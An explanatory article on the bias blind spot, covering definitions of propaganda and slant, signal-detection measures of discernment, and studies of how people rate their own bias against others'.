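# The bias blind spot in reading: why people overrate their ability to notice propaganda and bad arguments

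## What noticing bias in a text involves

The bias blind spot is the tendency to rate oneself as less subject to biases than other people. Many readers believe that propaganda, slanted news and bad arguments sway others, but that they would notice these things themselves. Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023) note in *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* that people consistently assume they are less likely than others to believe misinformation. They cannot all be right, since no more than half of any group can be above its median. Psychologists have examined the belief mainly by comparing what people say about themselves with how they do on tests. Philosophers and communication scholars have debated what propaganda is, and so what there is for a reader to notice.

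A reader who supports a cap on rents in her city might read two articles about it, one by a tenants' group and the other by a landlords' association. The tenants' article calls recent rent rises "extortionate", opens with a family of five who had to leave the neighbourhood, and omits the drop in new building that followed a similar cap elsewhere. The landlords' article calls the cap a "rent seizure", opens with a retired couple who cannot pay for a new roof, and omits the number of evictions. The facts in both articles are correct. She is annoyed by the tricks in the landlords' article and could list them, but she thinks the tenants' article made its case well, if a little warmly. If asked whether she can tell when someone is feeding her propaganda, she would say yes and cite the landlords' article.

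Her yes bundles four claims together:

1. She sees slant, such as loaded words and missing facts.
2. She sees flaws in arguments, where the premises fail to support the conclusion even though the wording is fair.
3. She knows when a text has changed her mind.
4. She does all this better than other people.

Each claim needs its own check. To test whether she notices slant, a researcher would ask her to pick out the slanted sentences from a mixed set. To test whether she notices bad arguments, the researcher would ask her to judge reasoning that someone has already assessed without regard to the appeal of its conclusion. To find out whether she knows when her mind has changed, the researcher would record her opinion before and after reading and compare the difference with her own account of it. Comparing her with other people would require their scores on the same tests. Her memory of the landlords'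 article is evidence only about whether she notices slant against her own side. She could also be right about one claim and wrong about another. She might spot "rent seizure" at once, yet the story of the retired couple might leave her slightly less sure of the cap without her realizing it.

### Propaganda, slant and persuasion

Two prominent scholarly definitions of propaganda do not require lying, although many people think of propaganda as deliberate lies. The word was more neutral at first. It comes from a Vatican body founded in 1622 to spread the Catholic faith, and it became pejorative partly because that body's job included opposing Protestantism. Scholars have not returned to the neutral sense.

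The communication textbook *Propaganda & Persuasion* (Jowett and O'Donnell, 2015) defines propaganda as a "deliberate, systematic attempt" to shape what people perceive, think and do, so that their response serves the propagandist. The definition doesn't require the message to be false. Jowett and O'Donnell call messages "white propaganda" when they come from an openly identified source and are mostly accurate. Their examples include American television's coverage of the Olympics, which reported the results correctly while playing up American superiority. "Black propaganda", which hides its source and spreads fabrications, is closer to the popular idea of propaganda.

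In *How Propaganda Works*, the philosopher Jason Stanley (2015) defines propaganda as a contribution to public discourse that someone presents as the embodiment of an ideal, such as freedom or health. Supporting propaganda tends to advance that ideal, but by emotional or other non-rational means. One of his examples is a frightening warning on a cigarette packet. Undermining propaganda tends to erode the ideal it appeals to. In *Precis of How Propaganda Works*, Stanley (2016) gives the example of Southerners in the American Civil War who invoked freedom to defend secession, and with it a social order built on slavery.

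Stanley argues that a propagandist need not say anything false. He imagines a non-Muslim American politician who says, "There are Muslims among us." The statement is true, and the politician makes it to sow fear. Stanley argues that such a remark need not convey the falsehood that Muslims are dangerous, because a speaker can rely on false beliefs the audience already holds without stating or implying them, and the fear itself is neither true nor false. He also argues that propaganda can be sincere. Hitler believed what he said about the Jews, though he also had strategic reasons for saying it.

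On either definition, a reader who wants to recognise propaganda needs to know things that are not on the page. She needs to know the sender's plans and interests under Jowett and O'Donnell's definition, and what the message tends to do to the ideal it invokes under Stanley's. Stanley accepts that, as a result, it will often be unclear at the time whether a contribution is propaganda, and that the charge will always be political. His account of institutions makes recognition harder still, because a news station that claims to report everything relevant to voters but regularly withholds some of it is a vehicle of propaganda even if it never broadcasts a propagandistic statement. A viewer could read every line of the station's transcripts without finding anything wrong.

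Both definitions have unclear boundaries. *What is Propaganda?*, a chapter in an open textbook, replaces "propaganda" with "teaching" in Jowett and O'Donnell's definition and shows that much of it still fits, since teachers also want to shape perceptions and direct behaviour. Jowett and O'Donnell acknowledge that one person's propaganda may be another's education. *Propaganda about Propaganda* (2017), a critical review of Stanley's book, agrees with Stanley that propaganda need not be false, but finds his definitions contradictory and both too broad and too narrow.

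Researchers can test readers on something narrower, which is whether they notice slant, a choice of words, facts or emphasis that favours one side of a dispute. Jowett and O'Donnell's chapter gives many examples of slanted wording, such as "Healthy Forests Initiative" for a policy that increased the cutting of timber, "collateral damage" for dead and injured civilians, and "food insecurity" for hunger. Slant in the choice of facts is harder to see, because the reader has to know what the writer left out. Writers can also slant a text without intending to, as when a columnist believes every word. A text can be slanted while every statement in it is true, as in both of the rent articles, so fact-checking won't catch slant.

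Jowett and O'Donnell describe persuasion, by contrast, as an interactive process in which the persuader wants a voluntary change, both parties stand to gain, and the audience can generally hear the other side. They admit that persuaders sometimes mislead, but persuasion can also be entirely honest, as when a doctor shows a patient her own blood pressure readings and convinces her to eat less salt. A change of mind therefore doesn't prove manipulation, and a reader who says she would know if a text had changed her mind is claiming that she would notice the change, not that she would resist it.

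All of these are properties of texts and their writers, whereas myside bias is readers' tendency to judge evidence and arguments more favourably when these support what they already think. In the rent example, the two articles are about equally slanted, but she receives them differently. The tenants' piece is a congenial text, meaning that she already agrees with its conclusion, and the landlords' piece is an opposing text.

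### Why catching slant is not enough

Suppose a researcher tests two readers on 40 sentences about rents, 20 slanted and 20 fair, in mixed order. To be sure which are slanted, the researcher wrote each fair sentence first and then a loaded version of it. Each reader flags the sentences she thinks are slanted. Reader A flags 14 of the slanted sentences and 6 of the fair ones. Reader B, who prides herself on spotting bias, flags 19 of the slanted sentences and 16 of the fair ones.

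If the researcher counts only the slanted sentences each reader caught, B scores much higher, but B also flagged most of the fair sentences. A reader who flagged all 40 sentences would catch every slanted one without showing any ability to tell slanted sentences from fair ones.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of statistics and perception research in the 1950s, separates the two things that B's score mixes up. One is discernment, the ability to tell slanted from fair (or true from false) on the test items. The other is the response threshold, which is how readily a person calls an item slanted or false, whatever its actual quality. In the theory, each sentence gives the reader a stronger or weaker impression of slant, and she flags those that exceed her threshold. Slanted sentences give stronger impressions on average, but the two sets overlap, because some fair sentences sound loaded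 and some slanted ones sound innocent. If she lowers her threshold, she catches more slanted sentences but also wrongly flags more fair ones. To catch more while wrongly flagging fewer, she needs better discernment, which shrinks the overlap.

The standard measure of discernment is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two average impressions:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of slanted sentences that a reader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of fair sentences that she flags. Her score is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.524 and 30% becomes −0.524. Reader A, with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, scores 0.524 − (−0.524), or about 1.05. Reader B, with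 a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 80%, scores 1.645 − 0.842, or about 0.80. A reader who cannot tell slanted sentences from fair ones scores 0.

The measure of the threshold is c, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, define as the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed. A c of zero means that the person leans neither way, and a negative c means that the person says "slanted" readily.

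| | Slanted sentences flagged | Fair sentences flagged | Right answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 28 of 40 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Reader B | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 23 of 40 | 0.80 | −1.24 |

So B catches more slant than A but is worse at telling slanted from fair. Real readers can behave like B. In *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements*, participants correctly identified 79.2% of the false news items but only 47.2% of the true ones, though the test had just six items.

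Counting right answers also puts A ahead, but this method doesn't work in general. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes one person with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and another with 98% and 50%. The first gets 84% of the answers right and the second 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2 and differ only in how much evidence they need before saying yes.

The measure d′ is independent of the threshold only if both sets of impressions follow bell curves with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the equal spread in particular is often doubtful. Short tests also give noisy scores. If Reader B had let two more fair sentences pass, her d′ would have been 1.12, higher than A's. Forty sentences are too few to rank these two readers with any confidence, which is one reason Dobbs and colleagues used 140 headlines. (They score a hit when someone calls a true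 headline true, so in their results a positive c marks a person who readily says "false".) A researcher can remove the threshold by showing two sentences side by side and asking which one is slanted, but people rarely read articles that way.

Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the wording of the instructions on reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict but not how well they could tell the guilty from the innocent. Similarly, a lesson about propaganda could lead readers to flag more texts as biased and feel more perceptive without making them any better at telling slanted texts from fair ones.

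*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* lists myside bias as a third reason why people accept false information, separate from poor discernment and from a threshold that lets too much through. This bias can go unnoticed, as in the rent example. Suppose 20 of Reader A's 40 sentences came from the tenants' article and 20 from the landlords', with ten slanted and ten fair in each. She flags 5 slanted sentences and 1 fair one in the tenants' article, and 9 slanted sentences and 5 fair ones in the landlords'. Her discernment is the same for both, with a d′ of 1.28, but her threshold c is 0.64 for the side she likes and −0.64 for the side she doesn't. Her totals are still the 14 slanted and 6 fair sentences that made her look perfectly even-handed, so a test that doesn't score congenial and opposing texts separately would miss the bias.

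### Overrating one's score and one's rank

A reader can overrate herself in two ways, which Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. Overestimation is thinking she got more answers right than she did, as when she gets 28 of 40 right and believes she got 34. Overplacement is ranking herself higher among other people than her results warrant, as when she puts herself in the top tenth of 100 test-takers although 50 of them did better.

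Moore and Healy find that people's errors in estimating their own scores and in comparing themselves with others often go in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy explain this without appealing to vanity. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they shift both guesses towards what they expected beforehand, and they shift the guess about others further. Suppose someone expects a typical score of 20 out of 40, takes a hard test and gets 12. She might guess 14 for herself and 17 for everyone else, which overestimates her score but still places her below average.

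By that account, overplacement should be greatest on tasks that feel easy. Spotting the tricks in an article one disagrees with feels easy, and Reader A was thinking of the landlords' article when she said yes.

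## How people rate their own bias against other people's

Psychologists usually measure the bias blind spot by comparing how people rate themselves with how they rate others. The researcher describes a bias in a few sentences, calling it an "effect" or a "tendency" so that people are less reluctant to admit to it. Participants rate how strongly they show the tendency themselves, on a scale from "not at all" to "very much", and then rate somebody else, often "the average American" or the average student in their class. Subtracting the self-rating from the other person's rating gives the gap for that bias, and a participant's blind spot score is the average gap over several biases.

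Suppose the reader in the rent example learns that people tend to judge new information more favourably when it fits their views. Asked how much she and the average person do this, she gives herself a 3 on a 7-point scale and the average person a 5, a gap of 2. If her gaps for two other biases are 1 and 0, her score is the average, 1. The researcher never looks at how she handled the two rent articles. The score compares her opinion of herself with her opinion of others, so it shows a mistake only if she is more biased than she thinks or other people are less biased than she thinks.

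### The first surveys

*The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) was the first study of this kind. In its first survey, 24 Stanford students in an advanced psychology class read about eight biases. Two relate closely to reading: biased assimilation (accepting or rejecting new information according to what one already believes) and the perception that media coverage is hostile to one's own side. The others included taking credit for successes while blaming failures on circumstances, and the halo effect, in which one good quality influences the judgment of a person's other qualities.

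On a 9-point scale, the students rated their own bias at 5.31 and the average American's at 6.75. They rated themselves lower on all eight biases, and the order of the ratings made no difference. They rated one of their parents about the same as themselves.

A Stanford psychology student may well be less biased than the average American, so the gap in the first survey could be accurate. For the second survey, Pronin and colleagues asked 30 students in the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, with students rating themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85. It was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases, which did not include biased assimilation or hostile media perception. Thirty people are too few to show that those two gaps were zero, but the survey gives little evidence that these students thought they handled information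 more fairly than their classmates did.

The second survey also covered three failings that people eventually notice in themselves: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and the planning fallacy, which is the habit of underestimating how long one's own work will take. The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these, at 5.68 against 5.05, a difference that could easily be chance. Pronin and colleagues took this as evidence that vanity alone doesn't explain the gap, since vain people would also claim to procrastinate less than others. They thought people rate themselves as less biased than others when they can't notice the bias in themselves.

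Pronin and colleagues tested that idea on 76 travellers waiting at San Francisco airport, who compared themselves directly with the average traveller there that day. Six psychology students had sorted 16 biases by how aware people eventually become of them, and by how badly they reflect on a person. The travellers claimed to be less susceptible than others by about half a point for biases that people seldom notice in themselves, and by almost nothing (0.04) for biases that they do notice. However, the unnoticed biases were mostly the embarrassing ones as well, and splitting the list by embarrassment gave the same pattern (0.61 for the more embarrassing biases and −0.05 for the others). The researchers could not separate the two explanations. They concluded that the two factors reinforce each other, because people who notice a failing in themselves come to see it as common and forgivable,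 while people who find a failing shameful try to get rid of it and deny whatever remains. Cruz and Mata (2025), in *Motivated bias blind spot*, give embarrassment more weight, reporting that people admit to more or less bias depending on how desirable the bias is.

### Denying a bias one has just shown

People answering a survey about biases in general can have other occasions and other people in mind. In a second study, Pronin and colleagues told 91 Stanford students about a bias that most of them had just shown. The students first rated themselves against other Stanford students on three good qualities (dependability, objectivity and consideration for others) and three bad ones (snobbery, deceptiveness and selfishness). Overall, 79 of the 91 rated themselves better than average. On the next page they read that 70–80% of people do this, and then said how they would rate on the most accurate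 and objective measures available.

Of the 79 students who rated themselves above average, only 24% expected the objective measures to rate them lower than they had rated themselves. Another 63% expected the measures to agree with them, and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some of these students were probably right, so Pronin and colleagues assumed that 46 of the 91 students, about half, really were above average and that all of them had said so. Even then, at most 46 of the 60 students who stood by their ratings could have been correct. At least 14 were therefore wrong, though the study can't identify which ones.

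The third study compared bias within 20 pairs of students who did not know each other. The students took a supposed test of social intelligence, matching 18 photographs to 18 self-descriptions. The experimenter then randomly assigned invented scores within each pair. One partner got 14 out of 18, supposedly better than 80% of students, and the other got 6, supposedly at the 30th percentile. Both then judged how valid the test was.

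In 15 of the 20 pairs, the partner with the high score rated the test more favorably. In those pairs, the high scorers gave it an average of 4.53 on a 7-point scale, and the low scorers gave it 2.13. Everyone then read a description of the tendency to believe in tests one does well on, looked at both scores and both ratings, and judged how much each person's score had influenced that person's rating. The average was 4.30 for their partners and 3.57 for themselves. When they were asked instead how much the rating reflected a "self-protective" tendency, the gap was smaller (4.07 for partners and 3.67 for themselves) and could have been due to chance.

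Most of the difference came from the winners, who rated their partner's verdict as far more influenced than their own (5.00 against 3.67). The losers rated the two almost equally (3.60 against 3.40). As Pronin and colleagues acknowledged, each student judged only a partner with the opposite result, never one with the same score and verdict. The students may therefore have thought that people in general are more biased than they are, or only that people who disagree with them are. The second possibility fits naive realism, the assumption that one sees things as they are and that those who disagree must have a distorted view. It also fits the rent reader, who found the tricks in the article she disagreed with.

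### Larger samples and a direct test of myside bias

The original surveys were small, with between 24 and 91 participants each. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated the comparison of eight biases and three failings with 969 people: 45 Hong Kong students, most of whom knew something about research on biases, and two samples of American online workers. The average gaps between people's ratings of themselves and of others in the three samples were 0.75, 1.15 and 1.80 points on the 9-point scale. The pooled effect size, *d*, was about 1.0. This is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of people's individual gaps, so if those gaps follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1.0 means that about 84% of people rate themselves as less biased than others.

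In its one departure from the original, the replication found that people also claimed to procrastinate less, fear public speaking less and plan better than others, with a *d* of 0.34. The original researchers had predicted no gap here, and Chandrashekar and colleagues attribute the earlier null result to the small sample. This weakens the argument from procrastination, because people evidently flatter themselves somewhat even about failings they can see, although the gap is still larger for biases they cannot see. The denials were also replicated. After reading about the better-than-average effect, 21% of participants in one sample and 18% in another said that objective measures would be less flattering than their own ratings. Those figures are shares of all participants, including those who had not rated themselves above average.

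*Bias in bias recognition* (Wang and Jeon, 2020) studied myside bias by asking 1,014 American online workers to predict particular judgments, which none of these questionnaires did. Each participant read 16 short everyday scenarios in which a prior belief might affect a judgment. In one, a professor personally likes a job candidate and has to evaluate the candidate's publication record, which is average for the department. Half the participants imagined being the professor and predicted their own evaluation, while the other half predicted the evaluation of a professor called Nancy. A score of +4 meant that the prior belief fully determined the judgment, and 0 meant that it made no difference.

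On average, participants predicted that prior opinions would have an effect of 0.26 on other people and 0.02 on themselves, a *d* of 0.43. (This *d* uses the spread of the scores themselves, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.0 above.) The gap is small on a 9-point scale, because they expected little effect on others and almost no effect on themselves. It was wider among participants who agreed more strongly with statements such as "People see what they want to see". In a second study with the same method, people also expected others to be more swayed than themselves by sexism, ageism, racism and class prejudice.

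The gap disappeared when Wang and Jeon had participants predict their own judgment and another person's in the same scenario, with the two starting from opposite attitudes. For example, one colleague dislikes Sarah, the other likes her, and both have to say whether her $50 donation is generous. Participants now expected their starting attitude to influence them (1.11) about as much as the other person's influenced that person (1.14). A control group that made predictions about two other people gave 1.46 to the person in the participant's place and 1.30 to the second. The comparison mainly made people more charitable to others, and Wang and Jeon conclude that it did not make them see more bias in themselves. Readers who compare themselves with their opponents may therefore not notice their own slant.

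### A scale for the blind spot

Some people see a much wider gap than others between their own bias and other people's, and these differences are stable. To measure the gap, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, wrote 27 descriptions of biases and kept the 14 that were most consistent with one another. Participants rate themselves and the average American on each, from 1 to 7. When 83 people took the test twice, about a week apart, their two scores correlated at 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Among another 661 people, the average gap was 1.48 points, and 85% showed a blind spot across the 14 items. Only one person reliably rated themselves as more biased than the average American.

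Scores on this scale have little to do with vanity. They were unrelated to narcissism and to a questionnaire on feeling superior to others, and only weakly correlated with self-esteem (0.15). In a separate sample of 156 people, high scorers rated themselves further above others on easy tasks, such as using a computer mouse, and further below others on hard ones, such as juggling. Pure self-flattery would have raised both ratings. The result resembles the pattern Moore and Healy describe for overplacement, the tendency to overrate oneself relative to others. Scopelliti and colleagues' explanation is that high scorers rely on their impression of themselves and take too little account of how well everyone else does.

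Scopelliti and colleagues then looked for consequences. In one study, 178 people guessed the weight of 30 household objects from pictures and dimensions, saw a guess that supposedly came from another participant, and could revise their own. The measure was the weight that each person gave to the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 10 pounds, is advised 20 and settles on 12 has given the advice a weight of 0.2. Participants with blind spot scores one standard deviation below average gave advice a weight of 0.223, and those one standard deviation above average gave it 0.164. If the advice were 10 pounds from their first guess, the low scorers would move about 2.2 pounds toward it and the high scorers about 1.6. The difference is reliable but small, and even the low scorers stayed mostly with their first guess.

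In the last study, 297 people read a short article about either the fundamental attribution error or an unrelated topic, then answered nine questions designed to produce the error. People make this error when they attribute someone's behaviour to personality although the situation would explain it, such as deciding that a nervous first-time bungee jumper is an anxious person. The article on the error reduced mistakes among people with blind spot scores below 2.55 but had no clear effect on people with higher scores. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that a large blind spot may make bias harder to correct.

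Their regression figures also support a different reading. Among people who read the unrelated article, each additional point on the blind spot scale went with about 14% fewer attribution errors. Among those who read the training article, the score made no difference. High scorers may have gained less from the training because they already made fewer errors without it. If so, they were right, at least about this error, to rate themselves as less biased than others.

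### The objection to the wording

The most serious doubt about these studies concerns what participants read before they give the two ratings. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, point out that participants are typically told that psychologists have found a certain tendency in people. In ordinary conversation, listeners assume that what they are told is true and relevant. A participant who then gave the average person a low rating for the tendency would be contradicting the researcher. But something can be true of people in general and not of her, so she can rate herself lower than others without misjudging anything. The gap therefore comes partly from the way the questionnaire is written. Mandel and colleagues add that if this is the main cause, the blind spot would have few harmful consequences outside the laboratory, and training people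 out of it would be a waste of effort.

They derived two predictions from this account and tested them in two experiments with 1,057 Canadians and Americans. Ratings of other people should cluster more tightly than self-ratings, because everyone has read the same statement about people, and more participants should place others above the midpoint of the scale than themselves. Both predictions held. In the first experiment, which used the 14 items of Scopelliti and colleagues, 74% placed others above the midpoint and 50% placed themselves there. In the second, the shares were 78% and 62%.

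But we would expect these results under other explanations too. People know a good deal about themselves and little about the average respondent, so self-ratings should vary more however the questionnaire is worded. And if people believe that others are more biased than they are, more of them will rate others above the midpoint. A stronger test would describe the tendency to all participants but tell only some of them that people show it, and neither experiment did this.

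The existing wordings allow a crude version of that test. Seven of the 14 descriptions attribute the tendency only to "some people", which is a much weaker claim than the other seven make. In the first experiment by Mandel and colleagues, the average gap was 0.49 points for the "some people" descriptions and 0.55 for the others. The ratings of the average respondent were also almost identical, at 4.78 and 4.70. The two sets describe different biases, so this is only suggestive, but a large effect of wording should have shown up. Pronin and colleagues switched to "some people" after their first survey to remove the pressure to call others biased. The gap shrank in their second survey, but they had also changed the comparison from the average American to classmates, so the cause is unclear.

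Whom people compare themselves with does seem to matter a great deal:

| Study | Compared with | Scale | Self | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronin and colleagues, survey 1 | average American | 1–9 | 5.31 | 6.75 | 1.44 |
| Pronin and colleagues, survey 2 | classmates | 1–9 | 5.05 | 5.85 | 0.80 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, Hong Kong | students at the same university | 1–9 | 5.60 | 6.35 | 0.75 |
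| Chandrashekar and colleagues, larger US sample | average American | 1–9 | 4.69 | 6.48 | 1.79 |
| Scopelliti and colleagues, first sample | average American | 1–7 | 3.97 | 5.40 | 1.43 |
| Mandel and colleagues, experiment 1 | average survey respondent | 1–7 | 4.20 | 4.73 | 0.53 |
| Mandel and colleagues, experiment 2 | average survey respondent | 1–7 | 4.36 | 4.84 | 0.48 |

The gap is about twice as wide, or more, when participants compare themselves with "the average American" as when they compare themselves with the average member of their own group. The samples differ in other ways, so the choice of comparison can't explain all of the difference. Still, if participants were only repeating what they had just read about people, that choice should hardly matter.

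Mandel and colleagues also cite the first survey's finding that students rated a parent as no more biased than themselves, which suggests that the gap vanishes when the other person is someone the rater knows well. Pronin and colleagues had attributed this result to students' reluctance to say they were less biased than a family member. *Everyone I don't like is biased*, published in May 2026, favours an explanation based on feelings. People in that study rated themselves as considerably less biased than an acquaintance they disliked. They knew that person too, so knowing someone well does not by itself close the gap.

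Wang and Jeon's results partly contradict the objection and partly support it. Their scenarios never stated that people are biased, yet participants still expected more bias in others than in themselves, so the gap does not depend on the standard wording. But the gap was wider among participants who already believed that bias is common. This fits a broader version of the objection, in which believing that people are generally biased, whether because of the questionnaire or from life, makes people expect more bias in others but raises their expectations of themselves less.

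### Whether a wide gap goes with less actual bias

People who rate themselves as much less biased than others might be correct. Mandel and colleagues call this the cognitive sophistication hypothesis. It first looked plausible because people with higher cognitive ability see a somewhat wider gap between their own bias and other people's. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, tested classic errors of judgment such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. The gap was no smaller for any of these errors among people with higher cognitive ability, and if anything it was larger. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors.

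The press sometimes reports this finding, which concerns only how people rate themselves, as evidence that clever people are more biased. In *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, a LessWrong forum discussion, a commenter objected that the magazine's article had made this mistake, noting that West and colleagues say most such biases are less common in people of higher ability.

Later results on cognitive ability are mixed. Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with a wider gap between their ratings of their own bias and other people's did slightly worse on a test of whether they check intuitive but wrong answers (a correlation of about −0.2). They found no relation between the gap and general decision-making skill. Mandel and colleagues measured ability with reasoning puzzles instead of the self-reported exam scores used in earlier work, and found a correlation of 0.20 with the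 gap in both experiments. More able participants rated their own bias lower in the first experiment and other people's bias higher in the second. The size of the gap alone doesn't show which of the two ratings is responsible.

The second experiment is more informative about the hypothesis, because its 404 participants also solved problems that reveal six of the biases they rated. If the hypothesis were right, people who claimed to be less prone than others to a particular bias would have shown less of it, but this held only for the halo effect. With six tests at the usual 5% level, there is about a one in four chance that at least one comes out positive by luck. Mandel and colleagues, who reject the hypothesis, also found that abler people showed less bias on three of the six problems, but that this did not explain why they had wider gaps.

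That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the method supports. Mandel and colleagues measured all six biases by comparing groups. To measure outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out), for example, a researcher typically shows one group a decision that ended well and another group the same decision ending badly, then compares their ratings. This measures a group's bias, but each person sees only one version, so it gives a poor estimate of any individual's. The study could easily have missed a modest link between people's self-ratings and their bias.

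Mandel and colleagues also tested the introspection illusion, the idea that people judge their own bias by looking inward, where it leaves little evidence, but judge other people's bias by their behaviour. In 2007, Pronin and Kugler had reported that people relied more on introspection when judging themselves and more on how people generally behave when judging others. Mandel and colleagues' participants instead said they relied more on how people generally behave in both cases, though this preference was weaker when they judged themselves. How closely a person fitted the expected pattern explained about 1% of the variation in blind spot scores, and none after accounting for ability and open-minded thinking. The test depends on people accurately reporting how they reached their ratings, which itself requires introspection.

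Studies have now found the gap between the ratings in student classes, airport queues, Hong Kong and online panels, using several wordings and several sets of biases. When people compare themselves with the average respondent to the same survey, the gap means that some ratings are wrong. The respondents are the people being averaged, so accurate ratings would give the same average for people's own bias and for the average respondent's. Mandel and colleagues found averages of 4.20 and 4.73, respectively. This difference does not show whether people underrate their own bias or overrate that of others. When the comparison is with the average American, the gap does not show that there is an error, because the people who answer such surveys may differ from Americans in general.

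The rent reader gave herself a 3 and the average person a 5, but these ratings don't show how she and other people actually judge texts that support their views and texts that oppose them. If her response threshold shifts between the two kinds of text as much as most people's does, her two-point gap is a mistake. If it hardly shifts, she rated herself correctly. The questionnaire gives her a blind spot score of 2 for that bias in either case.

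## Why looking inward does not reveal bias

When the rent reader gave herself a 3 for favouring information that fits her views, she probably remembered trying to be fair as she read the two articles. Most people would check themselves the same way. The main psychological explanation of the bias blind spot is that this check rarely finds bias, even when it is there.

### Reports about one's own reasons

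In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published an experiment in which college students watched a video interview with an instructor who had a foreign accent. He answered warmly in one version and coldly in the other, and students who saw the warm version rated his accent as more pleasant. According to Emily Pronin's chapter *The Introspection Illusion* (2009), the students didn't realise that his manner had affected their opinion of the accent, and they confidently claimed that his accent had made them like or dislike him.

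Trying harder to look inward doesn't seem to help. In 1981 Wetzel, Wilson and Kort repeated the experiment and told some students to introspect while they formed their impressions. According to *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004), these students showed as much bias as the others and were no better at recognising it.

In a second paper from 1977, Nisbett and Wilson argued more generally that people explain their own behaviour much as an onlooker with the same information would, by picking a plausible cause. People can often report accurately what they were thinking, but this doesn't tell them what produced the thought. Some of the paper's evidence is hard to check. In *The limits of introspection*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter looked up an example about whether people realised that a supposed pill had changed how well they tolerated electric shocks.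 They found nothing about this in the original 1966 article, because Nisbett and Wilson had relied on unpublished data.

### From an empty search to a clean verdict

Pronin builds on this work to explain the gap between self-ratings and ratings of others. The introspection illusion, as she calls it, works roughly like this:

1. Something biases a person's judgment without producing a thought or feeling that she would recognise as bias.
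2. When she wonders whether she was biased, she searches her mind for a biased motive, finds none, and concludes that she was fair.
3. She pays little attention to what she did, such as criticising every article from the other side.
4. She can't search other people's minds, so she looks at what they did and at what she believes about people in general.
5. If others tell her that they searched their own minds and found no bias, she gives this little weight.

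To test whether people treat their own feelings as evidence of bias, Pronin and her co-workers told students at a selective American university about a supposed plan to deduct 20% from the scores of applicants from the northeastern states. Most students (91%) opposed it, wherever they came from. All the materials were on purple paper, and the experimenter told some students that the colour had been annoying people. Northeasterners who heard this gave themselves lower bias ratings than northeasterners who did not. They apparently blamed their irritation on the paper and stopped counting it as a sign of bias. The remark did not affect the ratings of students from elsewhere. The effect only just reached statistical significance, so the study needs repeating.

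In another of her studies, college students in northern California voted on invented ballot measures, such as a larger maximum cargo size at the Port of Los Angeles. The researchers randomly assigned each measure to the Democrats or the Republicans. Voters strongly favored their own party's measures, but thought the party had influenced them less than observers did. Voters who had written down thoughts about their party's position were more willing to admit its influence. Observers read the same thoughts, but their ratings of the party's influence didn't depend on what the voters had written.

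### Judgments people have just made

If people deny bias because they look inward and find no sign of it, they should deny it most firmly for a judgment they have just made, when they have the most thoughts to examine. Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005), in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, tested this on 99 Cornell students, using predictions about six life events such as owning a home or getting lung cancer. One group predicted their own futures and then rated how much wishful thinking had affected the predictions. A second group rated another student's actual predictions. The remaining groups rated hypothetical predictions, either their own or the average student's. Students saw the least bias in predictions they had just made and the most in the average student's hypothetical ones. A second study, in which 127 students rated traits such as intelligence and likability, gave the same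 result.

The students in the second study also reported how they had looked for bias. On a 9-point scale, those judging themselves relied more on trying to work out what the person was thinking than those judging someone else did (5.38 against 4.39), and less on general ideas about how people behave (4.60 against 5.74). Mandel and colleagues later found only a weaker difference.

Students also used evidence differently when judging others and themselves. The further another student's predictions were from what people expected, the more bias students saw in them, with correlations of 0.45 in the first study and 0.39 in the second. When they judged their own answers, the correlations were −0.01 and 0.09. With only about 25 to 30 people in each group, neither study's difference between the correlations is reliable by itself.

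One result fits the introspection illusion less well. Students saw less bias in actual judgments than in hypothetical ones, but Ehrlinger and colleagues don't report that this drop was larger when students judged themselves. Students had no access to a stranger's thoughts, so introspection doesn't explain why they saw less bias in a stranger's actual predictions than in the average student's imagined ones. People may be kinder to a real individual than to an average.

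### Ignoring one's own behaviour

*Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (Pronin and Kugler, 2007) used the same sham test of social intelligence as the 2002 study of student pairs, but told every test-taker that they had done badly. The test-takers thought aloud into a tape recorder about whether the test was valid, then rated its validity and said how biased that rating might be. Observers saw each test-taker's score and rating, and half also heard the tape.

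The harsher test-takers were about the test, the more biased observers thought they were (a correlation of 0.48). Test-takers who criticised the test saw themselves as hardly more biased than those who praised it (0.17, which could be chance). In a second experiment, on people who rated themselves above average, the correlations were 0.34 for observers and 0.09 for the people themselves. With the two studies by Ehrlinger and colleagues, there are four comparisons in which people took more notice of others' behaviour than of their own.

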